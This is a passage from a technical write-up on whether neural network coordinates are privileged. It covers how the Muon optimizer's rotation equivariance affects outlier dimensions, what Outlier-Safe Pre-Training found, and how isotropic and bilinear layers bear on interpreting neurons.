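Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. Their activations are exactly what the down-projection receives, so together they account for everything the layer does. An autoencoder leaves out part of the activation, which can matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was a rough extrapolation, and newer autoencoders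 may do better. But anyone tracing circuits through autoencoder features still has to account for the missing part, as Arora and colleagues did by allowing an error term in their circuits.

Finally, researchers can follow a neuron through training. Its incoming and outgoing weights keep their place in the matrices, so they can compare the same neuron at every saved checkpoint, even if its meaning changes. Cammarata used this to watch neurons take on related meanings.

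Features learned at one checkpoint need an extra step to match them to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m training run. An autoencoder that explained 91% of the variance at its own checkpoint did worse than a constant guess at the other. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two checkpoints, the autoencoder explained 73% of the variance at the other checkpoint. Some of the remaining gap presumably reflects what the model learned between the checkpoints, but an imperfect match between the coordinates could also produce it.

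## Muon and other optimizers that ignore the axes

Muon is an optimizer that trains language models with less computation than Adam. It works on whole weight matrices and has no preferred axes, whereas Adam rescales every weight separately. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, switching to Muon removed outlier dimensions only when researchers also changed the normalization layers and the embeddings, so Adam may not be the only source of the residual stream's special axes.

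### One step of Muon

Muon updates each weight matrix $W$ on its own. Like gradient descent with momentum, it adds every new gradient $G$ to a fading sum of earlier ones, the momentum matrix $M$:

$$M \leftarrow \mu M + G$$

The constant $\mu$ is slightly below 1. Gradient descent would now subtract a small multiple of $M$ from the weights. Muon first splits $M$ into simple parts with a singular value decomposition (SVD):

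$$M = U\Sigma V^\top = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and all of them have length 1. The matrix turns $v_i$ into $u_i$ stretched by the singular value $\sigma_i$. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and steps along the result:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top$$

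For a square matrix, $UV^\top$ is the orthogonal matrix closest to $M$. Suppose, for example, that

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by 3 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 1. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which gives the identity matrix, so its step is equally strong in both directions. If $M$ were Adam's first gradient, Adam would keep only the signs of its entries, giving a matrix of ones. That matrix maps $(1,-1)$ to zero, so Adam's step leaves out the weaker direction.

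An exact SVD of every matrix at every step would take too long. Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article about speeding up this iteration, sets out the steps. Muon divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats the following update of the result, $X$, five times:

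$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,XX^\top X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Because $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ are identity matrices, $XX^\top X$ equals $U\Sigma^3V^\top$. Each round therefore leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and replaces every singular value $\sigma$ with $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$.

*PolarAdamW* (Zhang, 2026) lists the coefficients $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. With these, five rounds take a singular value of 0.01 to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. In the example, the initial division turns 3 and 1 into 0.95 and 0.32, and five rounds turn these into 0.75 and 1.13. The results are only roughly 1, but weak directions catch up with strong ones.

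### Why the update rotates with the gradient

If we rotate the residual stream by a matrix $R$, a weight matrix's gradient $G$ becomes $RG$ if the matrix writes to the stream and $GR^\top$ if it reads from the stream. Both have the form $PGQ^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ are rotations and one of them is the identity.

The momentum matrix is a weighted sum of gradients, so it becomes $PMQ^\top$. Substituting the SVD of $M$ gives

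$$PMQ^\top = PU\Sigma V^\top Q^\top = (PU)\,\Sigma\,(QV)^\top$$

The columns of $PU$ and $QV$ are still perpendicular and still have length 1, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. The right-hand side is therefore an SVD of the rotated matrix, with the same singular values as before. Setting them to 1 gives

$$(PU)(QV)^\top = P\,(UV^\top)\,Q^\top$$

Rotating the gradient rotates Muon's update in the same way. So if rotating the weights doesn't change the loss, a rotated copy of a model remains a rotated copy when both are trained with Muon.

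The Newton-Schulz iteration has the same property. If $X$ becomes $PXQ^\top$, then $XX^\top$ becomes $PXX^\top P^\top$, and every term of the iteration gains a $P$ on the left and a $Q^\top$ on the right. Muon also fits Singh's general form for equivariant updates, with $H(GG^\top) = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}$ when that inverse exists.

Rounding makes the property inexact. Muon usually runs the iteration in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Zhang rotated random matrices and measured how far Muon's update was from the correctly rotated one. The difference was 3 to 5% of the update's size in bfloat16 and about one part in ten million at full precision. For Adam's rule, the difference was about as large as the update.

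The optimizers also differ in how they measure the size of a step. Xie, Luo and colleagues describe gradient descent, Adam without its running averages, and Muon as each choosing the step that, to a first approximation, lowers the loss most among all steps up to a given size. Gradient descent measures size by the square root of the sum of squared entries, this version of Adam by the largest entry in absolute value, and Muon by the largest singular value. A rotation can change a matrix's largest entry but not the other two quantities.

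An optimizer's dependence on the axes affects the solution it reaches as well as the path it takes. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) solved a simple case exactly, using sign descent in place of Adam. Suppose a model with two weights has to turn the input $(3,1)$ into the output 1. Starting from zero, sign descent ends at the weights $(0.25, 0.25)$ and Muon at $(0.3, 0.1)$, both of which fit perfectly. If we rotate the input by 45 degrees, train, and rotate the weights back, Muon still gives $(0.3, 0.1)$, but sign descent now gives $(1/3, 0)$.

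### Adoption and savings

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and several large open models now use it. Qu and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* also lists GLM-5. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses MuonClip, a version of Muon with a safeguard against instability. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also cite a 2026 report from DeepSeek as an example of Muon at production scale.

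Muon needs an estimated half as much compute as Adam, according to two 2025 studies that Qu and colleagues cite. It also needs less memory because it stores one running matrix, rather than two, for each weight matrix.

However, each Muon step is slower than an Adam step. For an $n \times m$ matrix with $n \le m$, Adam's work is proportional to $nm$, while the work in Muon's matrix multiplications is proportional to $n^2m$. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, the iteration takes between 2% and 17% of total training time, depending on the set-up. Even at 17%, a Muon run with half as many steps as an Adam run would finish about 40% sooner. The article's method works mostly on the smaller $n \times n$ matrix $XX^\top$ and cuts the iteration's time by 40 to 50%.

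Most of Muon's gain over Adam comes from matrices other than the query and key matrices. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 160-million-parameter models in which Muon updated some matrices and Adam updated the rest. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam alone and 3.57 with Muon on all attention and MLP matrices. Using Muon only on the query and key matrices gave 3.89. Using it on all the other attention and MLP matrices gave 3.59, about 94% of the full improvement.

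In this model, which had no gating, switching the down-projection away from Adam lowered the loss more than switching any other single matrix. Even a developer who only wanted a lower loss would therefore have a reason to stop using Adam on a matrix that writes to the residual stream, where Adam can create outlier dimensions. In a gated model, the differences between single matrices were smaller, and switching the attention layer's value matrix helped most.

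### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent outlier dimensions in a model of practical size. They trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Llama's architecture, each on 100 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

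| Optimizer inside the layers | Optimizer for the embeddings | Normalization gains | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon | Adam | one per coordinate | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
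| Muon | Adam | one for all coordinates | no | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon | Adam | one for all coordinates | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

The second row shows the usual way to use Muon, which barely reduced the heavy tails. The large models that use Muon may therefore still have outlier dimensions if they also train their embeddings with Adam and keep a separate gain for each coordinate. Muon also didn't improve perplexity in this comparison, even though both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

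Developers have two reasons to keep Adam for the embeddings. Park and colleagues found that using Muon for them slowed training by another 6%, and earlier work had found that Adam trains embeddings better. But the embedding matrix also writes to the residual stream, so Adam can still create large coordinates in the stream. When Muon also trained the embeddings, excess kurtosis fell to 361.35.

The normalization gains are the other remaining coordinate-wise part. If one coordinate has a larger gain than the others, every layer that reads the stream receives a larger value for that coordinate, and the gradients depend on it too. Park and colleagues replaced the separate gains with a single learned number $\gamma$:

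$$\text{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

They kept the single scale trainable because fixed values either slowed early training or made later training unstable. Adding this single-scale normalization lowered excess kurtosis to 66.69. It isn't enough without Muon, since Elhage and colleagues found heavy tails in an Adam-trained model that also used a single scale.

The embedding projection is a trainable square matrix between the embeddings and the first layer, with another before the unembedding. Adam still trains the embeddings and rescales their updates along the axes of the embedding matrix, but the projection mixes those coordinates before they reach the residual stream. After training, one can multiply the projections into the neighbouring matrices, so they don't slow the finished model. Adding only the projection gave an excess kurtosis of 703.23 and the worst perplexity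 in the table.

The two additions together gave 0.04, a far larger reduction than either achieved alone. Park and colleagues suggest that an outlier formed anywhere in the network spreads to the rest. Symmetry gives a more precise reason why every coordinate-wise part matters. In the complete design, we can rotate the stream by changing only the projections and the weight matrices inside the layers. Muon updates all of these, and rotation doesn't affect the single gain. So if the random starting weights favour no direction, only rounding can distinguish one stream coordinate from another during training. Keeping a separate gain for each coordinate, or letting Adam act directly on what enters the stream, is enough to break this symmetry.

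By the same argument, a model that uses Muon throughout and single-scale normalization but no projection should score near 0. None of the six versions has that combination. Training such a model would test whether the projection does anything besides shielding the stream from Adam.

### One trillion tokens

Outliers could still have appeared later in training, so Park and colleagues trained the complete design on 1 trillion tokens, alongside an ordinary model trained with Adam. The complete design's excess kurtosis stayed low throughout. Its training took about 2% longer than with Adam, and its optimizer used a third less memory. Shampoo, another rotation-equivariant optimizer, would have slowed training by about 25%.

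The finished model was slightly worse than the Adam model, averaging 44.4 on ten benchmarks compared with 45.9, and scoring lower on nine of them. Each design was trained only once, but the results give no evidence that removing the stream's special axes made the model better at full precision.

The new model's advantage appeared when Park and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. The Adam model's average benchmark score fell to 26.5, close to guessing on several benchmarks, while the new model scored 35.7. Applying QuaRot's rotations after training removed most of this difference, leaving perplexities of 16.6 for the Adam model and 14.4 for the new one. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of an outlier-free stream without changing the optimizer.

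The excess kurtosis of 0.04 is weak evidence by itself about ordinary features. The symmetry of the training set-up is stronger evidence because it rules out any systematic preference for the axes. Researchers could check this by repeating de Varda and colleagues' comparison of native and rotated axes on the checkpoints that Park and colleagues released. The small advantage of the native axes should disappear.

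### Attention sinks without outliers

Many attention heads in the new model still put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. One explanation had treated outliers as a by-product of these sinks. A head might favour the first token by pushing the scores of all other tokens towards very large negative values, which would require large activations.

Park and colleagues found this pattern in the Adam model. Most scores in its sink heads were negative, and a few query and key coordinates had very large values. In the new model, the scores were more balanced, and the large values were spread over many coordinates. Sinks don't require outlier dimensions, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and a head can favour the first token without extreme scores for the others.

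The new model might still need the same kind of large sink feature, which could point in another direction. Comparing the length of the first token's vector in the two models would show whether the complete design removed the large feature or only moved it off the axes.

### Effects on weights and activations

Muon also changes how many directions a network uses. Ruan and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of the activations after each layer. They computed the share $q_i$ of the activations' total squared size along each singular direction and then

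$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

If $k$ directions have equal shares, the effective rank is $k$. The effective rank averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, whose stream has 768 dimensions. In a small vision transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam.

Rotating the activations changes none of the shares, so effective rank can't show whether features lie along the axes. It does show that Muon does more than turn Adam's large features away from the axes, because that alone would have left the effective rank unchanged. Even under Muon, though, the ten strongest directions made up 83% of the squared size in the GPT-2 model, compared with 86% under Adam.

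Models trained with Muon also performed better on damaged inputs. The language models made better predictions on text with typing errors and reached lower perplexity after fine-tuning on instructions. Ruan and colleagues relate these results to the wider spread of activations, but they didn't change the spread separately from the optimizer, so it may not be the cause.

*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) reports similar measurements inside the MLP layers, before and after the nonlinearity. In a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with Adam, the values entering the nonlinearity in early layers varied mainly along a few directions, and the nonlinearity spread them over many more. With Muon, the values were already spread out, and the nonlinearity changed their distribution less. Dion, a more efficient relative of Muon, gave results in between. The model trained with Muon had the lowest perplexity,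 and the values in its middle layers varied along the most directions.

Jha and Reagen's results don't mean that Muon makes the nonlinearity less important. They measured how evenly the variance is distributed, and a layer can compute something useful with each neuron without changing that distribution. Their measures also stay the same when the neuron activations are rotated, so they can't show whether single neurons have meanings.

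Treating strong and weak directions equally may help a model learn rare facts. Wang and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Adam and Muon both learned the frequent biographies well, but Muon was much better on the rare ones. The researchers explain this with a simple model in which one matrix stores many facts, each as an input vector paired with an output vector. In this model, a frequent fact contributes a large singular value to the gradient. Muon sets all singular values to 1, so it learns rare facts as fast as frequent ones.

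In the same model, Adam could learn all the facts evenly when each fact used its own coordinates, but it could learn some far better than others when they shared coordinates. Muon learned evenly in both cases. This suggests that Adam benefits when features lie along the axes. It doesn't show that Adam moves them there, because the vectors for the facts were fixed.

The choice of optimizer can also change which features a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained a small image network on pictures in which both a digit and an added pixel predicted the label. By the end of training, the network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel than the one trained on the same data with another optimizer. Learning weak patterns faster helps when they are rare facts, but it can also mean learning a misleading shortcut.

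### Hybrids that bring the axes back

Unlike Adam, Muon equalizes the singular values of each update and doesn't depend on the axes. Zhang built PolarAdamW to separate these two properties. PolarAdamW first rescales the momentum entry by entry, as Adam does, and then applies Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration. Its updates have roughly equal singular values but depend on the axes.

Zhang trained small image transformers on four random sets of 100 ImageNet classes. After 300 epochs, average accuracy was 80.0% with Adam, 84.4% with Muon and 85.8% with PolarAdamW. Most of Muon's advantage over Adam therefore didn't require independence from the axes. The smaller difference between Muon and PolarAdamW is harder to interpret, because Zhang applied weight decay to the matrices under PolarAdamW but not under Muon.

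Muon did better than PolarAdamW, reversing the earlier order, in networks that process three-dimensional point clouds. Zhang designed these networks so that turning the cloud doesn't affect the answer. Each layer contains many three-dimensional vectors, and mixing them with one another by a rotation gives an equally good description. With 16 vectors per layer, the average error was 0.0067 for Muon and 0.0074 for PolarAdamW. With 128, it was 0.0049 and 0.0063. Adam's error was about 0.010 at both sizes. These averages come from 100 runs for each size, all without weight decay.

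Zhang interprets the image results to mean that independence from the axes helps only when an architecture leaves the choice of axes free, which the matrices of an ordinary transformer do not. But a transformer's residual stream can also be rotated once the normalization gains are folded into the adjacent weights. The results might instead mean that the stream's symmetry matters little for accuracy, or that the benefits of Adam's rescaling outweigh it.

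Other researchers are adding coordinate-wise steps to Muon to improve its performance. AdaMuon rescales individual entries after the orthogonalization. Muon², which Zhang describes as the closest relative of PolarAdamW, rescales them beforehand and outperformed Muon in language-model training. An optimizer chosen only for speed could therefore bring back the dependence on axes that Muon had removed. It is unknown whether outlier dimensions would also return, because Zhang compared accuracy and prediction error rather than kurtosis.

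Not every such step affects the residual stream. NorMuon rescales the rows of each update, and each row holds the weights for one output. In the down-projection, each output is one coordinate of the stream. This matrix has more columns than rows, so exact orthogonalization already gives every row of its update a length of 1, and rescaling changes nothing. In the up-projection, each output goes to one neuron. This matrix has more rows than columns, so the rows of its update can still differ in length. NorMuon should therefore mainly even out the updates to different neurons, whose axes the architecture singles out anyway.

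### Why the neurons remain

Muon can't remove the privileged basis of the MLP neurons, because rotating them changes the function the layer computes. If we rotate the output of the up-projection by $P$, the gradient doesn't become $PG$, so the rotated model doesn't train as a rotated copy of the original.

Muon adds no preference for the neuron axes, but it follows gradients that already depend on them. With ReLU, for example, a neuron's incoming weights receive no gradient from a token that gives the neuron a negative input, so the momentum matrix contains information about single neurons before Muon transforms it. Bird's autoencoders were also trained with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, and their activations still clustered around the directions of the nonlinearity.

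Switching to Muon could still change how closely features align with the neuron axes. Adam also rescales updates along these axes, so replacing it removes one possible reason for features to align with them. If models trained with Muon also store more rare facts in the same number of neurons, each neuron might have to respond to more unrelated features. But the nonlinearity might favor alignment so strongly that the choice of optimizer doesn't matter.

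No published study appears to have compared the interpretability of neurons or sparse autoencoder features in models trained with Muon and with Adam. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses Muon to train autoencoders as an interpretability tool, rather than to train the model being interpreted. Its autoencoders for a small Qwen model learned up to five times faster with Muon than with Adam. Muon could also make such autoencoders less sensitive to the coordinates of the activations, since rotating the activations rotates Muon's updates to the encoder and decoder matrices in the same way.

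Comparing Kimi K2 with an Adam-trained model of similar size wouldn't settle the question, because the two would also differ in data and architecture. Fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon wouldn't settle it either, because the weights would still reflect the original training. Qu and colleagues found that a model fine-tunes slightly better with the optimizer used to pretrain it.

That experiment used two 561-million-parameter models trained on the same data, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned to similar benchmark scores. Researchers could use such a pair to test whether Adam contributes to the usefulness of neurons. They could trace circuits through the neurons of both models, as Arora and colleagues did for Llama, then repeat the tracing with rotated neuron activations. If the neuron circuits were equally small in both models and grew by the same factor after the rotation,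 the nonlinearity alone would be enough to keep neurons useful. If the Muon model's circuits were larger and grew less, Adam would account for part of the neurons' usefulness.

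## Layers that treat all directions alike

Muon leaves the neurons' privileged basis in place. Removing it requires replacing the elementwise nonlinearity with an isotropic function, one that treats all directions alike. Researchers have built small image classifiers this way, but in a standard transformer the same change would leave each MLP layer able to compute very little.

### Rescaling a vector by its length

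An isotropic activation function changes how long a vector is but keeps it on the same line through the origin:

$$f(x) = s(|x|)\,\frac{x}{|x|}$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of $x$, and $s$ is a function of one number. Suppose $x = (3,4)$ and $s$ is tanh. The length is 5 and $\tanh(5)$ is about 0.9999, so $f(x)$ is about $(0.6, 0.8)$. Elementwise tanh gives about $(0.995, 0.999)$, which nearly erases the difference between the two coordinates.

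If we first rotate $x$ by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes about $(-0.71, 4.95)$. Its length is still 5, so the isotropic function returns $(-0.14, 0.99)$, and rotating this back gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ again. Elementwise tanh returns $(-0.61, 1.00)$, which rotates back to $(0.28, 1.14)$, far from its output for the unrotated $x$.

The isotropic function commutes with every rotation $R$ because rotations preserve length:

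$$f(Rx) = s(|x|)\,\frac{Rx}{|x|} = R\,f(x)$$

The next weight matrix can therefore undo any rotation of the hidden vector, as it can in the residual stream, so the architecture no longer gives any coordinate a special role.

Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters (2021), in *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks*, call these functions radial rescalings. One of their examples, Step-ReLU, leaves a vector unchanged if its length is at least 1 and otherwise sets it to zero.

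### One nonlinear number per layer

A ReLU layer with 1,000 neurons makes 1,000 separate on-off decisions. An isotropic layer of any width computes a single number, $c = s(|x|)/|x|$, and multiplies every coordinate by it. With two hidden layers, the output is

$$y = c_1c_2\,W_3W_2W_1x + c_1c_2\,W_3W_2b_1 + c_2\,W_3b_2 + b_3$$

The $W$s are weight matrices, and the $b$s are biases, constant vectors that each layer adds. Only the numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the input in a nonlinear way. The rest is one linear map and three fixed vectors, and each further layer adds one more such number and one more fixed vector.

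Bird derives the general formula and notes that it could make these networks faster. The products of weight matrices are fixed, so a computer can multiply the input by all of them at once and then compute $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in order. An ordinary network has to finish each layer's matrix multiplication before starting the next. But the formula also shows that each layer adds only one nonlinear number, however wide it is, which makes these networks restricted.

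Without biases, an MLP layer with an isotropic activation function computes a linear map of its input, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Llama and many other language models have no biases in their MLP layers, so if they used an isotropic function instead of SwiGLU, each MLP layer could only add a rescaled linear function of the residual stream.

Extra width doesn't help either, because Ganev and colleagues prove that an isotropic layer needs at most one more coordinate than the layer before it. With $n$ inputs, the hidden vector $W_1x + b_1$ always lies in a space of at most $n+1$ dimensions, and the isotropic function can't move it out of that space. Rotating this space onto the first $n+1$ coordinates leaves the others at zero for every input. In one of their examples, a network with layer widths 1, 8, 16, 8 and 1 shrinks to widths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, which reduces its parameters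 from 305 to 34 without changing its outputs. If a transformer's MLP layer used an isotropic function, about three quarters of its hidden coordinates would be redundant at the usual fourfold widening.

### What depth can make up for

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough, but isotropic networks need depth. Ganev and colleagues prove that deep networks with Step-ReLU can approximate any continuous function that becomes nearly affine (a linear map plus a constant) far from the origin. Hidden layers of width $n+m+1$ are enough for a network with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs.

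The proof covers the relevant region with small balls and uses one layer for each ball. Each layer uses an extra dimension to shift all the vectors so that only those in its ball have a length below 1. Step-ReLU collapses those vectors to a single point, and the next weights move that point to a separate location. A final affine map then sends every point to roughly the right output.

This can take a very large number of layers. Suppose the function has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the network must approximate it to within 0.1. The bound from Ganev and colleagues is then $16^{10}$, or about a trillion layers. Trained networks may need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that a network of practical depth can do what a ReLU network does. It also covers only Step-ReLU, and Bird notes that no general theorem exists for isotropic functions.

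### Accuracy on images

In a small test, Ganev and colleagues compared an isotropic network with a ReLU network at matching noisy copies of handwritten digits to one of three originals. Both networks classified every test image correctly, but the isotropic network, which used Step-ReLU, had a test loss of 0.0027, compared with 0.0041 for the ReLU network. Ganev and colleagues suggest that isotropic functions suit this task because the noise is also the same in all directions.

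Bird compared isotropic tanh with elementwise tanh on six image datasets, using networks with two to five hidden layers of 500 or 1,000 coordinates each. The table shows test accuracy in percent for each function's best architecture and for the largest architecture.

| Dataset | Elementwise, best | Isotropic, best | Elementwise, largest | Isotropic, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.2 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 95.2 |
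| EMNIST (letters A to J) | 93.3 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.8 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photographs) | 45.2 | 46.0 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 18.7 | 19.6 | 12.3 | 17.0 |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | 14.2 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 12.4 |

Bird emphasizes that isotropic tanh does better than elementwise tanh in large networks on the harder datasets, but this is mostly because elementwise tanh gets worse as the networks grow. When each function is used in its best architecture, isotropic tanh does better on only two of the six datasets, by less than one percentage point each. Bird also used the same training settings throughout, so the large elementwise networks might have done better with a different learning rate.

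The comparison doesn't include ReLU or SwiGLU, and Bird presents isotropic tanh as a placeholder rather than the best choice. The comparison also leaves out language models. Bird sketches how parts of the method might apply to attention and convolution but reports no experiments on either.

### Turning a weight matrix into a list of numbers

Isotropic functions allow changes to a trained network that elementwise functions rule out. Bird starts with a matrix $W_2$ between two isotropic functions and computes its singular value decomposition, $W_2 = R\Lambda Q^\top$, where $\Lambda$ holds the singular values on its diagonal. Because the isotropic functions commute with $R$ and $Q$, the neighbouring matrices can absorb both:

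$$y = (W_3R)\,f\big(\Lambda\,f(Q^\top W_1x + Q^\top b_1) + R^\top b_2\big) + b_3$$

The output is the same, but the middle layer now multiplies each coordinate by its own number. If the layer has $N$ coordinates, this reduces its $N^2$ weights to $N$. The neighbouring matrices remain dense, so this works only for every other matrix. As a network becomes wider and deeper, the saving approaches half of all parameters.

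Bird's experiments reduced the networks' parameter counts by between 3.9% and 37.1%. The largest reduction came from a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 1,000 coordinates. Three of its five square matrices became diagonal, which reduced the parameter count from 8.08 million to 5.08 million and changed accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Reductions were smallest on Caltech-256, because the first matrix takes 12,288 pixel values as input and contains most of the weights.

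This saving comes from removing redundant parameters. A rotation in $N$ dimensions has $N(N-1)/2$ free angles, about half as many as a square matrix has weights. Every hidden layer of an isotropic network can be rotated without changing the network's function, so about half of its parameters are redundant. An elementwise network of the same size doesn't have this redundancy, so the saving is an advantage only if the isotropic network performs as well as the elementwise one with half as many effective parameters.

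It also wouldn't apply to a standard transformer, where no MLP matrix lies between two isotropic functions. The up-projection takes its input from the residual stream, so absorbing $Q$ would require rotating the stream for all the other layers too. Bird considers this too complex for the current method.

### Adding and removing neurons

Bird mainly uses the decomposition to change a layer's width during training. Once the matrix before a layer is diagonal, each hidden coordinate has one singular value, which measures how strongly that coordinate depends on the layer's input. If the value is near zero, the coordinate is almost constant and can be removed.

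The removed coordinate may still have a bias $b$, which adds $b^2$ to the vector's squared length and so affects every other coordinate. Bird corrects for this with an extra parameter, the intrinsic length, which the layer adds to the squared length. This parameter increases by $b^2$ when the coordinate is removed.

Bird adds a coordinate with its singular value and bias set to zero, so it has no effect on the output, whatever its outgoing weights are. At least one of those weights should be nonzero, or the new coordinate would receive no gradient and training would never change it.

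Bird tested this on classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 coordinates, without retraining them. On Caltech-256, adding up to 75 coordinates to a layer changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. Removing 50 changed them by about 4% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Removing 75 changed them by over 60% and cut accuracy by more than half. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell much less, by at most about 0.1 percentage points when 75 were removed.

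In another experiment, layers grew and shrank automatically as Bird added and removed tasks. With three tasks active, accuracy on each was within 0.2 percentage points of a fixed-width network's, though some layers kept growing.

### Normalization and the optimizer

Other parts of the network can still single out the axes after the activation function is replaced. Normalization with a separate gain for each coordinate does this, and so does batch normalization, which rescales each coordinate by its own spread across a batch of examples. Single-scale RMSNorm does not, because it is an isotropic function with constant $s$.

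RMSNorm makes an isotropic activation function redundant if one directly follows the other. If RMSNorm comes first, it gives every vector the same length, so an activation function that scales vectors based only on length multiplies them all by the same constant. If the activation function comes first, RMSNorm erases its changes to the vectors' lengths. Bird suggests dividing by the average length over a batch instead, which keeps the differences in length between examples.

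Bird trained these classifiers with AdamW, a version of Adam, which could have reintroduced some preference for the axes. Bird didn't test for this. A network without any special axes would need both isotropic functions and a rotation-equivariant optimizer such as Muon.

### Rescaling small blocks

A designer could also divide the hidden vector into blocks and rescale each block by a function of its own length. This is an ordinary elementwise function, such as tanh, when each block is one coordinate, and it is fully isotropic when one block covers the whole vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, blocks of 64 coordinates would give each MLP layer 224 nonlinear scaling factors instead of one, which would make widening the stream useful again.

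Rotating the coordinates within a block would not change the function, but mixing two blocks of different lengths would. The architecture would single out 224 subspaces but no axes inside them, much as rotary position encoding singles out planes. Interpretability researchers would have to study blocks instead of neurons. If a block held several unrelated features, researchers would need another method, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

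Small blocks are already common in networks that must respond predictably when an image or object is rotated. *Vector neurons*, for example, treat each unit as a three-dimensional vector. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024) shows that if a rotation-equivariant network uses elementwise functions, its output can't change when the input rotates. Such a network can't perform tasks like segmentation, where the outline of an object should turn with the object.

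Ganev and colleagues suggest using block-wise functions to combine isotropic and elementwise designs in ordinary networks, but leave this to future work. For language models, block-wise functions look more promising than full isotropy because they keep many separate nonlinearities. Experiments would have to determine the best block size.

### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers keep their neurons but make it possible to analyse the layer without them. They compute

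$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

and have no other nonlinearity, so every neuron is a product of two linear functions, $(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x)$. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) builds on a suggestion by the researcher Lee Sharkey that this makes such layers easier to interpret.

Suppose we want to know what makes the layer write in a certain direction $u$ of the residual stream. Neuron $i$ writes along its column $p_i$ of the down-projection, so the total amount is

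$$\sum_i (u\cdot p_i)\,(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x) = x^\top B\,x$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and $u$. Its eigenvectors $e_j$ are perpendicular directions in the input, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give their importance:

$$x^\top B\,x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(e_j\cdot x)^2$$

For example, a neuron that computes $x_1x_2$ is equivalent to one that computes $\frac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \frac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, so the eigenvectors lie along the diagonals. With many neurons, $B$ is summed over all of them before we find its eigenvectors, so one eigenvector can describe the combined effect of neurons that mean little separately. Rotating the residual stream rotates the eigenvectors with it.

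This method needs no text or images, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find only features that occur in its training data. *Weight-based Decomposition* found eigenvector features with sparse interactions, and reported that weight decay and added noise during training made the features easier to interpret. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) found low-rank structure in layers trained on a variety of tasks, so a few eigenvectors accounted for most of what a layer did. It also used the weights to study how layers in language models compute output features from input features.

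The language-model analysis still relied on sparse dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to find the features on both sides. Without a known output feature, there is no obvious choice of $u$ in the middle of a network. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, so they can't match all the features of a layer that stores overlapping features in superposition. The method also works on only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in a row multiply four linear functions together, which no single matrix can describe.

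Bilinear layers have a practical advantage over isotropic ones because they already work well in language models. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* cites earlier results in which bilinear layers outperformed ReLU layers and did only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

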